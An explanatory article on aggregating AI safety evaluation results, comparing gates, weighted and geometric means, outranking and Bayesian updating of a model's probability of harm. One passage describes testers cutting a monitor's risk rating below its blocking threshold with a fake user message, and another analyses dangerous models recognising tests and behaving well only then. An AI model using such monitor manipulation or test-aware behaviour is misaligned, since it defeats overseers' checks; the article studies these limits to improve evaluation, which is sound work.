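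Gates do not help with a danger that no detector detects. A model from another company wrote 124 further cases without access to the detectors, and the gates let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions. The best weighted sum let through the same 35. Some of these were harmless placeholders or outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but after Zabolotnii set such cases aside, 16 of 62 still got through.

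Somebody may also be able to get past a gate on a graded score by manipulating the score. Zabolotnii cites a research system that halted any action that a monitoring model rated at least 3 out of 10 for risk. Testers inserted a fake user message, which cut one harmful action's average rating from 8.1 to 3.7. The rating fell below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs.

### False alarms accumulate

Suppose a developer uses twenty gates, and measurement error makes each one wrongly fail a safe model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a safe model passes all twenty with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so the developer rejects it about 64% of the time. The rejection rate would be 5% if the errors always occurred together and 100% if no two ever did.

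Measurement error also makes the minimum too low on average when several dimensions are about equally safe, because the overall score comes from whichever dimension had the unluckiest test result. Suppose a model's true score is 0.95 on every dimension and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected minimum is about 0.93 with five dimensions and 0.91 with twenty. This bias is negligible for the invented assistant, because its lowest score, 0.30, is so far below the next that random error would almost never change which is lowest.

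Under a minimum rule or a set of pass-or-fail gates, adding a test can worsen the overall result but never improve it. A developer that wants a good result therefore has a reason to test less. An agreed list of mandatory tests removes much of this incentive if a missing result counts as a failure.

### Whether false alarms are the cheaper mistake

Gilda and Gilda respond to the charge of excessive caution by arguing that overestimating an evaluation's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Whether this justifies a particular set of gates depends on how many safe models they hold back for each dangerous one they stop, and on what else the developer could do.

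Suppose that 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, each on just one of the twenty dimensions, where its true score is three standard deviations of measurement error below a safe model's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a gate on that dimension that wrongly fails 5% of safe models will catch the dangerous model 91% of the time. Lowering the threshold until the gate wrongly fails only 0.25% of safe models reduces the catch rate to 58%. Using about 1.9 times as many scenarios in each test would bring the catch rate back to 91%, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios.

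| Choice of gates | Safe models held back, out of 980 | Dangerous models held back, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrongly fails 5% of safe models | 629 | 19.3 |
| Lower thresholds, so each wrongly fails 0.25% | 48 | 11.9 |
| Lower thresholds and 1.9 times as many scenarios | 48 | 18.3 |

These are expected numbers, and they include dangerous models that fail a gate unrelated to their danger by chance. The option in the first row stops about seven more dangerous models than the option in the second, but it also holds back 581 more safe ones. It is the better choice if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 80 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

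If the harm is $100 million and the delay costs $1 million, the ratio is 100 and the reply succeeds. But if only one dangerous model in ten would cause that harm, the expected ratio is 10 and the reply fails. Delay can also do harm. Zabolotnii mentions delayed medical care and denied service among the possible effects of rules that block whenever there is doubt.

The reply is even weaker if the developer can run more tests. Compared with the third row, the original gates stop only one more dangerous model for the same 581 extra false alarms, so they would be the better choice only if missing a dangerous model were more than 500 times as bad as a false alarm. However, testing more scenarios reduces only random error, not the effect of evaluation awareness.

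Frequent false alarms also give companies a reason to change their thresholds. DeepMind's framework lets the company update an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable response to an alarm that went off too early, but a threshold the company can change after seeing the result gives less protection than one fixed in advance.

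## Averaging and weighing: methods from multi-criteria decision analysis

A gate uses only whether a result passes a threshold, and a minimum rule uses only the lowest result, so neither helps much in choosing between two acceptable versions of a model. An average uses every result. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, studies how to choose between options that are better in some respects and worse in others, and its theorems show when averaging is justified.

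The basic tool is the weighted sum:

V = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the raw result on dimension *i*, and v<sub>i</sub> is a *value function*, which converts that result to a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w<sub>i</sub> are positive and add up to 1. If all five weights are 0.2, the invented assistant scores (0.30 + 0.98 + 0.99 + 0.97 + 0.90) / 5, or 0.83.

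### What the formula assumes

*Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) is the manuscript of a textbook that analysts still cite for the conditions behind the weighted sum. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates the main condition. With three or more dimensions, a weighted sum can represent a decision-maker's preferences if and only if the dimensions are mutually *preferentially independent*, meaning that the trade-offs the decision-maker would accept among any group of dimensions do not depend on the levels of the others.

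The assistant's dimensions fail this condition because the acceptable trade-off between safeguards and honesty depends on capability. If no trial participant could complete the dangerous task even with the model's help, letting the share of successful attacks rise from 2% to 40% would add little misuse risk, and a small gain in honesty might justify it. But 70% of participants did complete the task, so the same change would multiply a substantial risk by about 20. Changing the weights or rescaling each score separately cannot solve this, because the theorem rules out every weighted sum of separately scaled scores.

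Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a multiplicative formula that allows for some interactions. For two dimensions with utilities u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 1, it is:

u = k<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + k k<sub>1</sub>k<sub>2</sub>u<sub>1</sub>u<sub>2</sub>

The constant k<sub>1</sub> is the overall utility when the first dimension is at its best and the second at its worst, and k<sub>2</sub> is the utility in the reverse case. The constant k takes the value that makes u equal 1 when both dimensions are at their best. If k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are both 0.9, the dimensions behave like barriers, and one good barrier is worth nearly as much as two. If both constants are 0.1, the dimensions behave like requirements, and a perfect result on one is worth little without the other. When k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>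 add up to 1, the last term disappears and the formula becomes a weighted sum.

In an early safety application that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They fitted a more general version of this formula to each pilot's answers, compared the choices it implied with the pilot's own choices on forty pairs of landings, and found the results satisfactory. The general version needed eight constants for three dimensions, which helps explain why analysts usually prefer a plain sum.

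A weighted sum also requires value functions that can validly be added. Smith and Dyer's article grew out of their disagreement about an Air Force study that used 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems. The project teams had agreed on the shape of each attribute's value function separately. Smith thought preferential independence was enough to justify adding the results. Dyer pointed out that defining each function separately requires further assumptions about how strongly people prefer one improvement to another.

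In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, between 0.2 and 1, by the square root of its length. If an analyst asks what quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6. The correct halfway point for a weighted sum is about 0.45, and the analyst can find it only by asking how many years the person would give up for each improvement in quality. Using 0.6 can reverse a ranking. With equal weights and length on a scale from 0 to 50 years, two years in perfect health would score higher than 12.5 years at quality 0.5, although this person prefers the longer life.

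The hypothetical developer made a similar mistake by scoring safeguards as one minus the share of successful attacks. On that scale, cutting the share from 60% to 59% counts as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. But if an attacker makes fifty independent attempts, the cut from 2% to 1% lowers the probability of at least one attack succeeding from 64% to 39%, while the cut from 60% to 59% makes almost no difference because an attempt will almost certainly succeed either way.

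### Weights that state a trade-off

People often set weights by asking how important each dimension is. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), warns against relying on importance alone. Safety matters greatly to somebody buying a family car, but it should have little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe.

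The guidance recommends *swing weighting* instead. On each criterion, the analyst scores the worst option 0 and the best option 100. The group then decides which of these swings from worst to best matters most and gives it a weight of 100. A swing that matters half as much gets 50. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the developer has two versions of the assistant that differ in only two respects. Attacks succeed against version A 2.0% of the time and against version B 1.9% of the time, while A exceeds its permissions in 12 of 400 scenarios and B in 28. If the developer gives safeguards against attacks a weight of 0.7 because it considers them more important in general, B wins by 70 points to 30 because of one fewer successful attack in a thousand. With swing weights, the developer might give 100 to the difference in permission breaches and 10 to the difference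 in successful attacks, and A would then win by about 91 to 9.

People's direct ratings of importance do not reliably reflect this effect of range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which weights obtained this way did not change with the range of outcomes, although the standard theory requires them to. A developer who adds a third version with much weaker safeguards must therefore reconsider the weights, because the swing on that criterion has grown.

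*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that would compensate for doing less well on another. Every set of weights, including equal weights, implies such trade-offs. One more successful attack in every hundred lowers the assistant's average of 0.83 by the same amount as four more breaches in 400 scenarios. The average is therefore unsuitable for a developer who would not accept that trade-off.

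### An average can hide a critical weakness

A weighted average can rank one system above another that is safer on a critical dimension, whatever weights the developer chooses. Lonkar (2026) gives a short proof in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Suppose the critical dimension has weight w, which is less than 1. System A scores 0 on that dimension and 1 on all the others, so its average is 1 − w. System B scores b on every dimension, so its average is b. If b is between 0 and 1 − w, A has the higher average even though it is worse on the critical dimension.

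With five equal weights, A averages 0.80 despite failing completely on the critical dimension, and beats a system that scores 0.79 on everything. The same problem occurs with less extreme scores than those in the proof. If the invented assistant had no working safeguards, its average would fall only from 0.83 to 0.63, and it would still meet a pass mark of 0.60.

Giving the critical dimension a very large weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even at a weight of 0.9, a fall of 0.10 on that dimension lowers the total score by only 0.09, and improvements elsewhere can raise it by as much as 0.10. Lonkar concludes that a score may be used to rank systems that have already met the critical requirements, but "it should not determine feasibility". Lonkar writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any weighted average.

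### The geometric mean

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

G = s<sub>1</sub><sup>w<sub>1</sub></sup> × s<sub>2</sub><sup>w<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × s<sub>n</sub><sup>w<sub>n</sub></sup>

The geometric mean of the assistant's five scores is 0.76, the fifth root of their product (about 0.254). This is lower than the arithmetic mean because the geometric mean penalises uneven scores. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so Lonkar's system A would come last. However, high scores can still offset a milder weakness. A system that scores 0.50 on the critical dimension and 1 on the other four gets 0.87, which beats a system that scores 0.80 on all five.

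The best-known switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean came in 2010, when the United Nations Development Programme revised its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Under the arithmetic mean, a good result in one area could offset a poor one in another at a constant rate, however poor that result was. The programme wanted to limit this substitution and to ensure that a 1% fall in any of the three component indices had the same effect on the total.

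In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion objected to the tradeoffs between income and life expectancy that the new formula implied. Zimbabwe's average annual income was $176 per person, barely above the $163 that the index treated as zero. Its income component was therefore about 0.01, so a tiny gain in income raised it by a large percentage. An extra year of life expectancy counted the same as about 50 cents of extra annual income per person in Zimbabwe, and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Under the old formula, an extra year was worth about a tenth of average income in any country below the income ceiling, or roughly $18 in Zimbabwe.

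Ravallion pointed out that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still improve its score with slight economic growth. Defenders of the index replied that it measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, so nobody should read its exchange rates as the price of a life. That answers the charge that the index undervalues poor people's lives, but a country's rank still depends on those rates. Ravallion also noted that other formulas could limit how much a gain in one component offsets a loss in another without such extreme results.

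The geometric mean produces an equally odd trade-off for the invented assistant. Suppose the share of successful attacks rises from 2% to 5%, while the share of participants who complete the dangerous task falls from 70% to 69%. The geometric mean stays almost the same, because a one-point gain on the lowest score offsets a three-point loss on a high one. But if misuse risk is proportional to the product of the two rates, it is now about 2.5 times as high.

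### Moving towards the worst result

The ordered weighted average, which Gilda and Gilda take from Ronald Yager's 1988 work, lets a developer choose a combined score between the mean and the minimum. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 for the scores from best to worst, the assistant gets 0.69. The weights apply to ranks rather than to particular evaluations, so the developer cannot use them to make safeguards count for more than honesty.

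The next table shows how four rules respond when only the safeguards change.

| Share of attacks that succeed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ordered weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.712 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.300 |
| 2% | 0.828 | 0.760 | 0.691 | 0.300 |
| 0.1% | 0.832 | 0.763 | 0.693 | 0.300 |

Cutting the share from 2% to 0.1% makes success twenty times rarer, yet no rule's result changes by more than 0.004. The geometric mean is sensitive to scores near 0, but for safeguards the most important differences are often between scores near 1. A developer could correct this with a better value function for safeguards, but the fixed scale from 0 to 1 makes the problem easy to miss.

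Gilda and Gilda also propose capping each score according to the kind of evidence behind it. The cap is 0.70 for judgments by a language model, 0.85 for automated metrics, 0.95 for controlled human studies and 1.00 for formal proofs. If a language model had graded the assistant's alignment audit, the audit's 0.99 would count as 0.70 and the arithmetic mean would fall to 0.77. The caps stop weak evidence from producing a near-perfect score, but the capped score mixes confidence in the evidence with the safety of the system.

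### Lexicographic rules

A *lexicographic* rule compares options the way a dictionary orders words. The developer ranks the dimensions by priority and chooses the option that does best on the first. Each later dimension matters only if options tie on all the earlier ones, so no gain on a lower-priority dimension can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one.

Comparing models on one priority at a time, moving to the next only to break ties, is too strict for noisy measurements. If permissions come first, a model with 12 breaches in 400 scenarios ranks above one with 13, even if the second is far more honest. Exact ties are rare, so the lower priorities almost never affect the ranking.

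Treating small differences as ties seems an obvious remedy, but it can produce a circle. Suppose the developer ignores differences of up to 0.02 on permissions and then compares honesty:

| Version | Permissions | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.970 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.955 | 0.85 |
| R | 0.940 | 0.90 |

Q beats P, because their permission scores count as tied and Q is more honest. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because P's permission score is 0.03 higher, which is too much to count as a tie. Fixed bands, such as "0.95 and above", prevent such circles because two versions in the same band as a third must also share a band with each other. However, a tiny difference can then decide the result if the two scores fall on either side of a boundary.

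### Outranking and the veto

Beginning in the 1960s, the French operations researcher Bernard Roy developed ELECTRE, a family of methods that treat the comparison more like a vote. The *concordance* is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria on which one option is at least as good as another. The first option *outranks* the second if the concordance is high enough and the first does not fall too far behind on any single criterion. A *veto threshold* sets how far behind is too far, however well the option does on the other criteria.

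ELECTRE TRI, a later variant, compares options with a fixed standard. Suppose the hypothetical developer gives the five dimensions equal weight and requires a concordance of at least 0.75 for release.

| Dimension | Assistant | Standard | At least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of misuse capability | 0.30 | 0.60 | No |
| Misuse safeguards | 0.98 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Alignment audit | 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes |
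| Staying within permissions | 0.97 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Honesty about its own work | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes |

The assistant meets the standard on four dimensions, so it has a concordance of 0.80 and passes. If the developer adds a veto for any capability shortfall of more than 0.25, the assistant fails, because its shortfall is 0.30. When the standard is fixed, this veto is equivalent to a capability gate at 0.35.

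The new verdict is right only if capability should have a veto. The safeguards act on the same pathway to harm, so a veto on capability alone repeats the minimum rule's mistake. If the developer instead vetoes a shortfall of more than 0.10 on safeguards, the assistant passes, but any version fails if more than 15% of attacks against it succeed.

Outranking suits results in different units because each criterion needs only its own order and its own veto threshold. But it ignores the size of any advantage, so a safeguard score of 0.951 counts for as much as a perfect one. Like majority voting, it can also produce cycles, in which A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A. Or neither of two options may outrank the other, in which case the developer at least learns that the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

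### Two composite scores from 2026

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present a public dashboard that lets users change the aggregation method and see the effect. It covers the four kinds of risk in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, varying each item's wording and framing and placing it in a simulated work setting.

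Users can view either a model's average score across these conditions or its "worst-case" score, which counts only the lowest score on each item. All 18 models score lower in the worst-case view, by between 14 and 37 points. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36.

Such a fall can occur even if no single kind of wording defeats the model. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time under each of five conditions, independently. Its average is 90, but its worst-case score is 59, because it answers safely under all five conditions for only 59% of items. That inconsistency still matters, since an attacker can rephrase a request. Some of the fall may also come from faulty rewording. A human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items tested the same harm as the originals, and only 67% did for manipulation.

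The dashboard's worst-case view averages the lowest scores over all the items, so it is not a minimum rule. The overall scores also average the four risks. In the published overview, which appears to show the worst-case view, Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 is the mean of four risk scores that range from 59.8 for manipulation to 85.7 for weapons.

The dashboard uses a geometric mean for a different purpose, which is to combine safe behaviour, s, with a published index of general capability, c:

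score = s<sup>1 − w</sup> × (100 − c)<sup>w</sup>

Users choose the weight w. At w = 0.5, a model that scores 80 on behaviour and 60 on capability gets 57, while a worse-behaved but weaker model that scores 50 on behaviour and 20 on capability gets 63. Treating weaker models as less dangerous is reasonable, but the formula depends on an arbitrary endpoint for the capability index, as the Human Development Index did with income. A model that reached 100 on that index would score zero for any positive w, however well it behaved.

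Emmerson and colleagues also surveyed 21 users. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

A composite score also has measurement error. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) examines how to calculate this error when the score combines measures of accuracy, explainability and robustness from the same test cases. An unusually easy sample can raise several of these measures together, so their errors are correlated. For an equal-weight average of *p* measures with equal standard errors and an average correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (p − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent.

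In one example, Sokolov and colleagues multiplied the scores of two credit-scoring models tested on the same 300 loan records. The combined score was 0.827, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence would have given an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. If the required score were 0.79, the narrower interval would indicate a clear pass, but the correct interval extends below 0.79, so the result would be inconclusive. In a simulated system that checked an AI agent's actions before and after they happened, assuming independence made the interval 11.0% too narrow.

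Assuming that errors are independent can also make the interval too wide, because some errors are negatively correlated. In simulations with known true scores, 95% intervals that ignored the correlations contained the true score between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time. A developer therefore cannot treat independence as a cautious assumption.

The uncertainty of the minimum is harder to estimate when the lowest scores are nearly tied. If one score is clearly the lowest, the minimum has the same uncertainty as that score. Near a tie, a small change in the data can change which score is lowest, and the two usual methods of calculating an interval may both fail. When Sokolov and colleagues pushed two scores towards a tie, one method gave an interval 27% narrower than the other for one model and 23% narrower for a second. In such cases, they recommend looking at the scores' separate intervals or using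 a method designed for the problem.

### Where averaging is the right method

Averaging is right when several results measure the same quantity. If five people grade the same transcripts for honesty, the average of their grades is usually more accurate than any one grade. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 45% of a single grader's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all five trust confident answers too much, it is 77%, and adding more graders could not bring it below 71%.

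More precise measurements should count for more, so the usual weights are proportional to 1 divided by the square of each standard error. Suppose one honesty test gives 0.90 with a standard error of 0.01 and another gives 0.94 with a standard error of 0.02. The first gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined estimate is about 0.91. If two results differ by much more than their standard errors can explain, the tests are probably not measuring the same thing, and the developer should find out why before averaging them.

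A weighted sum is also useful for ranking options that have already passed every gate. In the British guidance, options that fail a minimum standard are removed before the rest are scored. The assumptions behind the sum are also easier to meet at this stage, because the remaining options tend to differ less. For instance, if the share of participants who complete the dangerous task varies only between 68% and 70%, the value of stronger safeguards hardly depends on which version the developer considers. Keeney notes that a simple formula can be a good approximation even where its conditions do not hold exactly.

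Version A's 91 points show only that it is better than version B on the differences the developer cares about. They don't show whether A is safe enough, because two dangerous versions could produce the same totals. The guidance also calls for varying the weights to see whether the order changes. The ranking here is robust, because version B would overtake A only if the developer cared more about reducing successful attacks from 2.0% to 1.9% than about reducing breaches from 28 to 12.

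## Updating a probability of harm: Bayesian combination

Bayesian updating estimates how likely the assistant is to do harm, which a weighted sum does not. Because it works with probabilities, the evaluation results do not need a common scale.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A probability of 10%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem then takes this form:

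posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

To use any result, the developer needs to know how probable it would be from a dangerous AI model and how probable from a safe one. For a count of failures, a statistical model gives both probabilities. For a test score or an expert's rating, the developer needs results from AI models already known to be dangerous or safe.

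Suppose the hypothesis is that the invented assistant commits a severe act in at least one session per 1,000, and the alternative is that it never does. Suppose also that the developer asks outside experts to review the assistant. The figures in the last two rows are invented.

| Result | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe act in 3,000 audit sessions | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
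| 12 permission breaches in 400 scenarios | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Reviewers report no concern | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The product of the three ratios is about 0.037, which lowers a prior of 10% to a posterior of about 0.4%. The breaches raise the probability of danger, and the other two results lower it.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether the assistant is dangerous. If the reviewers had formed their opinion by reading the audit transcripts, multiplying would count much of the evidence twice.

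### The clean audit on its own

The 0.050 in the first row is the probability of 3,000 clean sessions at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. The hypothesis also covers higher rates, but 3,000 clean sessions would be even less likely at those rates, so using the lowest rate is the cautious choice.

The 10% prior could come from the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. The probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose eight earlier models had all turned out safe would therefore assign the ninth a 10% chance of being dangerous. The formula assumes that the new model belongs to the same population as the earlier ones, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a new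 product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

With that prior, the posterior after the audit is:

(0.10 × 0.050) / (0.10 × 0.050 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55%

The 0.55% is the probability that the assistant is dangerous, not the probability of harm. A dangerous assistant would commit about 1,000 severe acts in a million sessions, so the expected number is 0.55% of 1,000, or 5.5.

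### If a dangerous model might recognise the test

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous assistant would recognise the audit as a test and behave well throughout. The probability of a clean audit from a dangerous assistant rises from 0.050 to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.050, or 0.24, and the posterior becomes 2.6%.

| Clean sessions | Posterior with no chance of recognition | Posterior with a 20% chance |
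|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.55% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 2.2% |

More clean sessions cannot bring the last column below 2.2%. Before the audit, there was a 2% probability (10% × 20%) that the assistant was both dangerous and able to recognise the test. Clean sessions are not evidence against that possibility, because such an assistant would produce them as reliably as a safe one. They can only eliminate the 8% probability that the assistant was dangerous but unable to recognise the test, which leaves 2/92, or about 2.2%.

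The limit arises because recognition affects every session at once. If a dangerous assistant instead had a separate 20% chance of recognising each session as a test, its observed rate of severe acts would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to 0.8 in 1,000. The posterior after 3,000 sessions would be 1.0%, and further sessions would keep lowering it.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model could behave well in tests and badly in deployment by responding to an input feature that is rare in tests but common in deployment. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a safety case that infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model cooperated.

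The developer would gain more from making the audit harder to recognise than from making it longer. If the chance of recognition were 5% instead of 20%, the same 3,000 sessions would give a posterior of 1.1%, which is lower than the developer could reach at 20% with any number of sessions. The 20% is invented, but evaluators have begun to measure how often models recognise tests.

### The most that a clean result can show

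Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, raise the same question about how much a clean result is worth. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines an evaluation's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a null result, meaning no harmful output in *n* trials, the likelihood ratio is:

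[(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

Here q<sub>1</sub> is the probability that one trial elicits harm if the model's risk is elevated, and q<sub>0</sub> is the same probability if its risk is acceptable. The formula assumes that the trials are roughly independent and that the rule for scoring harm stays fixed.

With q<sub>1</sub> = 0.001, q<sub>0</sub> = 0 and n = 3,000, this gives the clean audit's ratio of 0.050. But an acceptable model may have a harm rate above zero. Kaur usually compares a given harm rate with half that rate, because developers' safety reports often claim a reduction of about that size. With q<sub>0</sub> = 0.0005, the audit's ratio is 0.22, and a prior of 10% falls to 2.4%.

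Rarer harms require far more testing. Suppose an evaluator again compares a rate with half that rate. Cutting the odds of the higher rate to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts if that rate is 1 in 100, but 46,049 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and Kaur concludes that such suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

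In this analysis, a single harmful output can be evidence for a lower rate of harm. If 520 prompts produce one harmful output, the odds that the rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of nearly seven, because a rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five on average.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure doesn't change the odds. The share of successful attacks therefore does not show how informative a test is. To measure q<sub>1</sub>, Kaur recommends a *positive control*, running the same procedure on a model already known to have the dangerous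 capability.

Trials are easy to overcount. Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if each probe is based on the reply to the last. Repetitive prompts can also inflate the count. If the 3,000 audit sessions were 25 variations on each of 120 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.1 between variations, they would be equivalent to roughly 880 independent sessions. Assuming no chance of recognition, the posterior would then be about 4.4% instead of 0.55%.

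Test recognition violates the independence assumption more seriously. Kaur's formula approaches zero as *n* grows, whereas the ratio in the recognition example cannot fall below 0.20. Kaur acknowledges that a model that uses one strategy in every session it classifies as a test would tighten the ceiling. A positive control would not reveal this problem if the control model behaved the same in tests as elsewhere.

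### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers met these limits long before anybody tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini considered software that has run for a time t<sub>0</sub> without failing. If the assessor starts from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, the probability that the software will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

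It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. If we count sessions instead of hours, the assistant would have a 50% chance of completing another 3,000 without a severe act, and a 0.3% chance of completing a million.

Some systems have to meet far higher standards. An assessor who starts from ignorance would need to see software run for a billion hours without failure to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another billion. A strong prior reduces the testing needed, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the assessor essentially has to believe the software meets the requirement before the test starts. Evidence of a good development process helps, but in their view not dramatically.

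Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. The exception is a system that rarely receives inputs in service but can be tested quickly. With one input a month in service and a tenth of a second per test, the wait falls to 16 days.

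AI developers have some of this advantage, because they can run many copies of a model at once. But a person or a program has to judge every session, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Suppose the assistant handles 100 million sessions a year and commits a severe act in one session per 10 million, or ten a year. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30 million sessions without a severe act, all realistic and correctly judged.

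### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, not just for two. Few assessors could defend their beliefs in that much detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that choosing a prior distribution for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions. These assumptions matter most when a test has produced few failures or none.

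*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor for only a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the result from the worst one. In the version that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) present in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, an expert states one belief: with confidence 1 − x, the system's failure probability is no higher than *y*. Before any testing, the worst prior puts all of that confidence at exactly *y* and all of the doubt at certain failure. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most:

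x + y − xy

This result is demanding because, to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the expert must be 99.91% confident that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000.

The chance that a safety argument is wrong can easily add more risk than the argument estimates. In slides for an engineering workshop, Strigini (2025) gives the example of an argument for a mishap probability of 1 in 10 million that has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mishap probability would be 1 in 100 when the argument is wrong, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000. Strigini suggests looking for a weaker backup argument. If other facts guaranteed a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 even when the main argument was wrong, the overall probability would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

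Failure-free operation quickly rules out very high failure rates, because a system that nearly always failed would already have failed. Suppose the hypothetical developer is 90% confident that the assistant's rate of severe acts is at most 1 in 10,000. Before the audit, the worst-case probability of a severe act in the next session is about 10%. After 3,000 clean sessions, it is 1.13 in 10,000. The worst-case prior now puts the remaining 10% of probability on a rate of about 4.5 in 10,000, which is high enough to affect the result even though an assistant with that rate would have a good chance of completing the audit without a severe act.

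More clean sessions could never bring this bound below 1 in 10,000, since the developer has stated no belief about lower rates. Bishop and colleagues show that the bound can fall further if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. An engineer might defend that belief for a simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but it would be hard to defend for a general-purpose AI model.

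The worst prior depends on the claim being assessed. Suppose the developer wants to know the probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, rather than the chance of a severe act in the next session. The worst prior consistent with the same stated belief then places the doubtful 10% just above 1 in 1,000, which gives an answer of 0.74%. This is higher than the earlier 0.55% because that calculation treated a safe assistant as perfect. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one claim's worst prior to assess another claim makes the result too optimistic.

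They also use driverless cars to show how much a prior can change the amount of testing needed. To be 95% confident that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a standard statistical test requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

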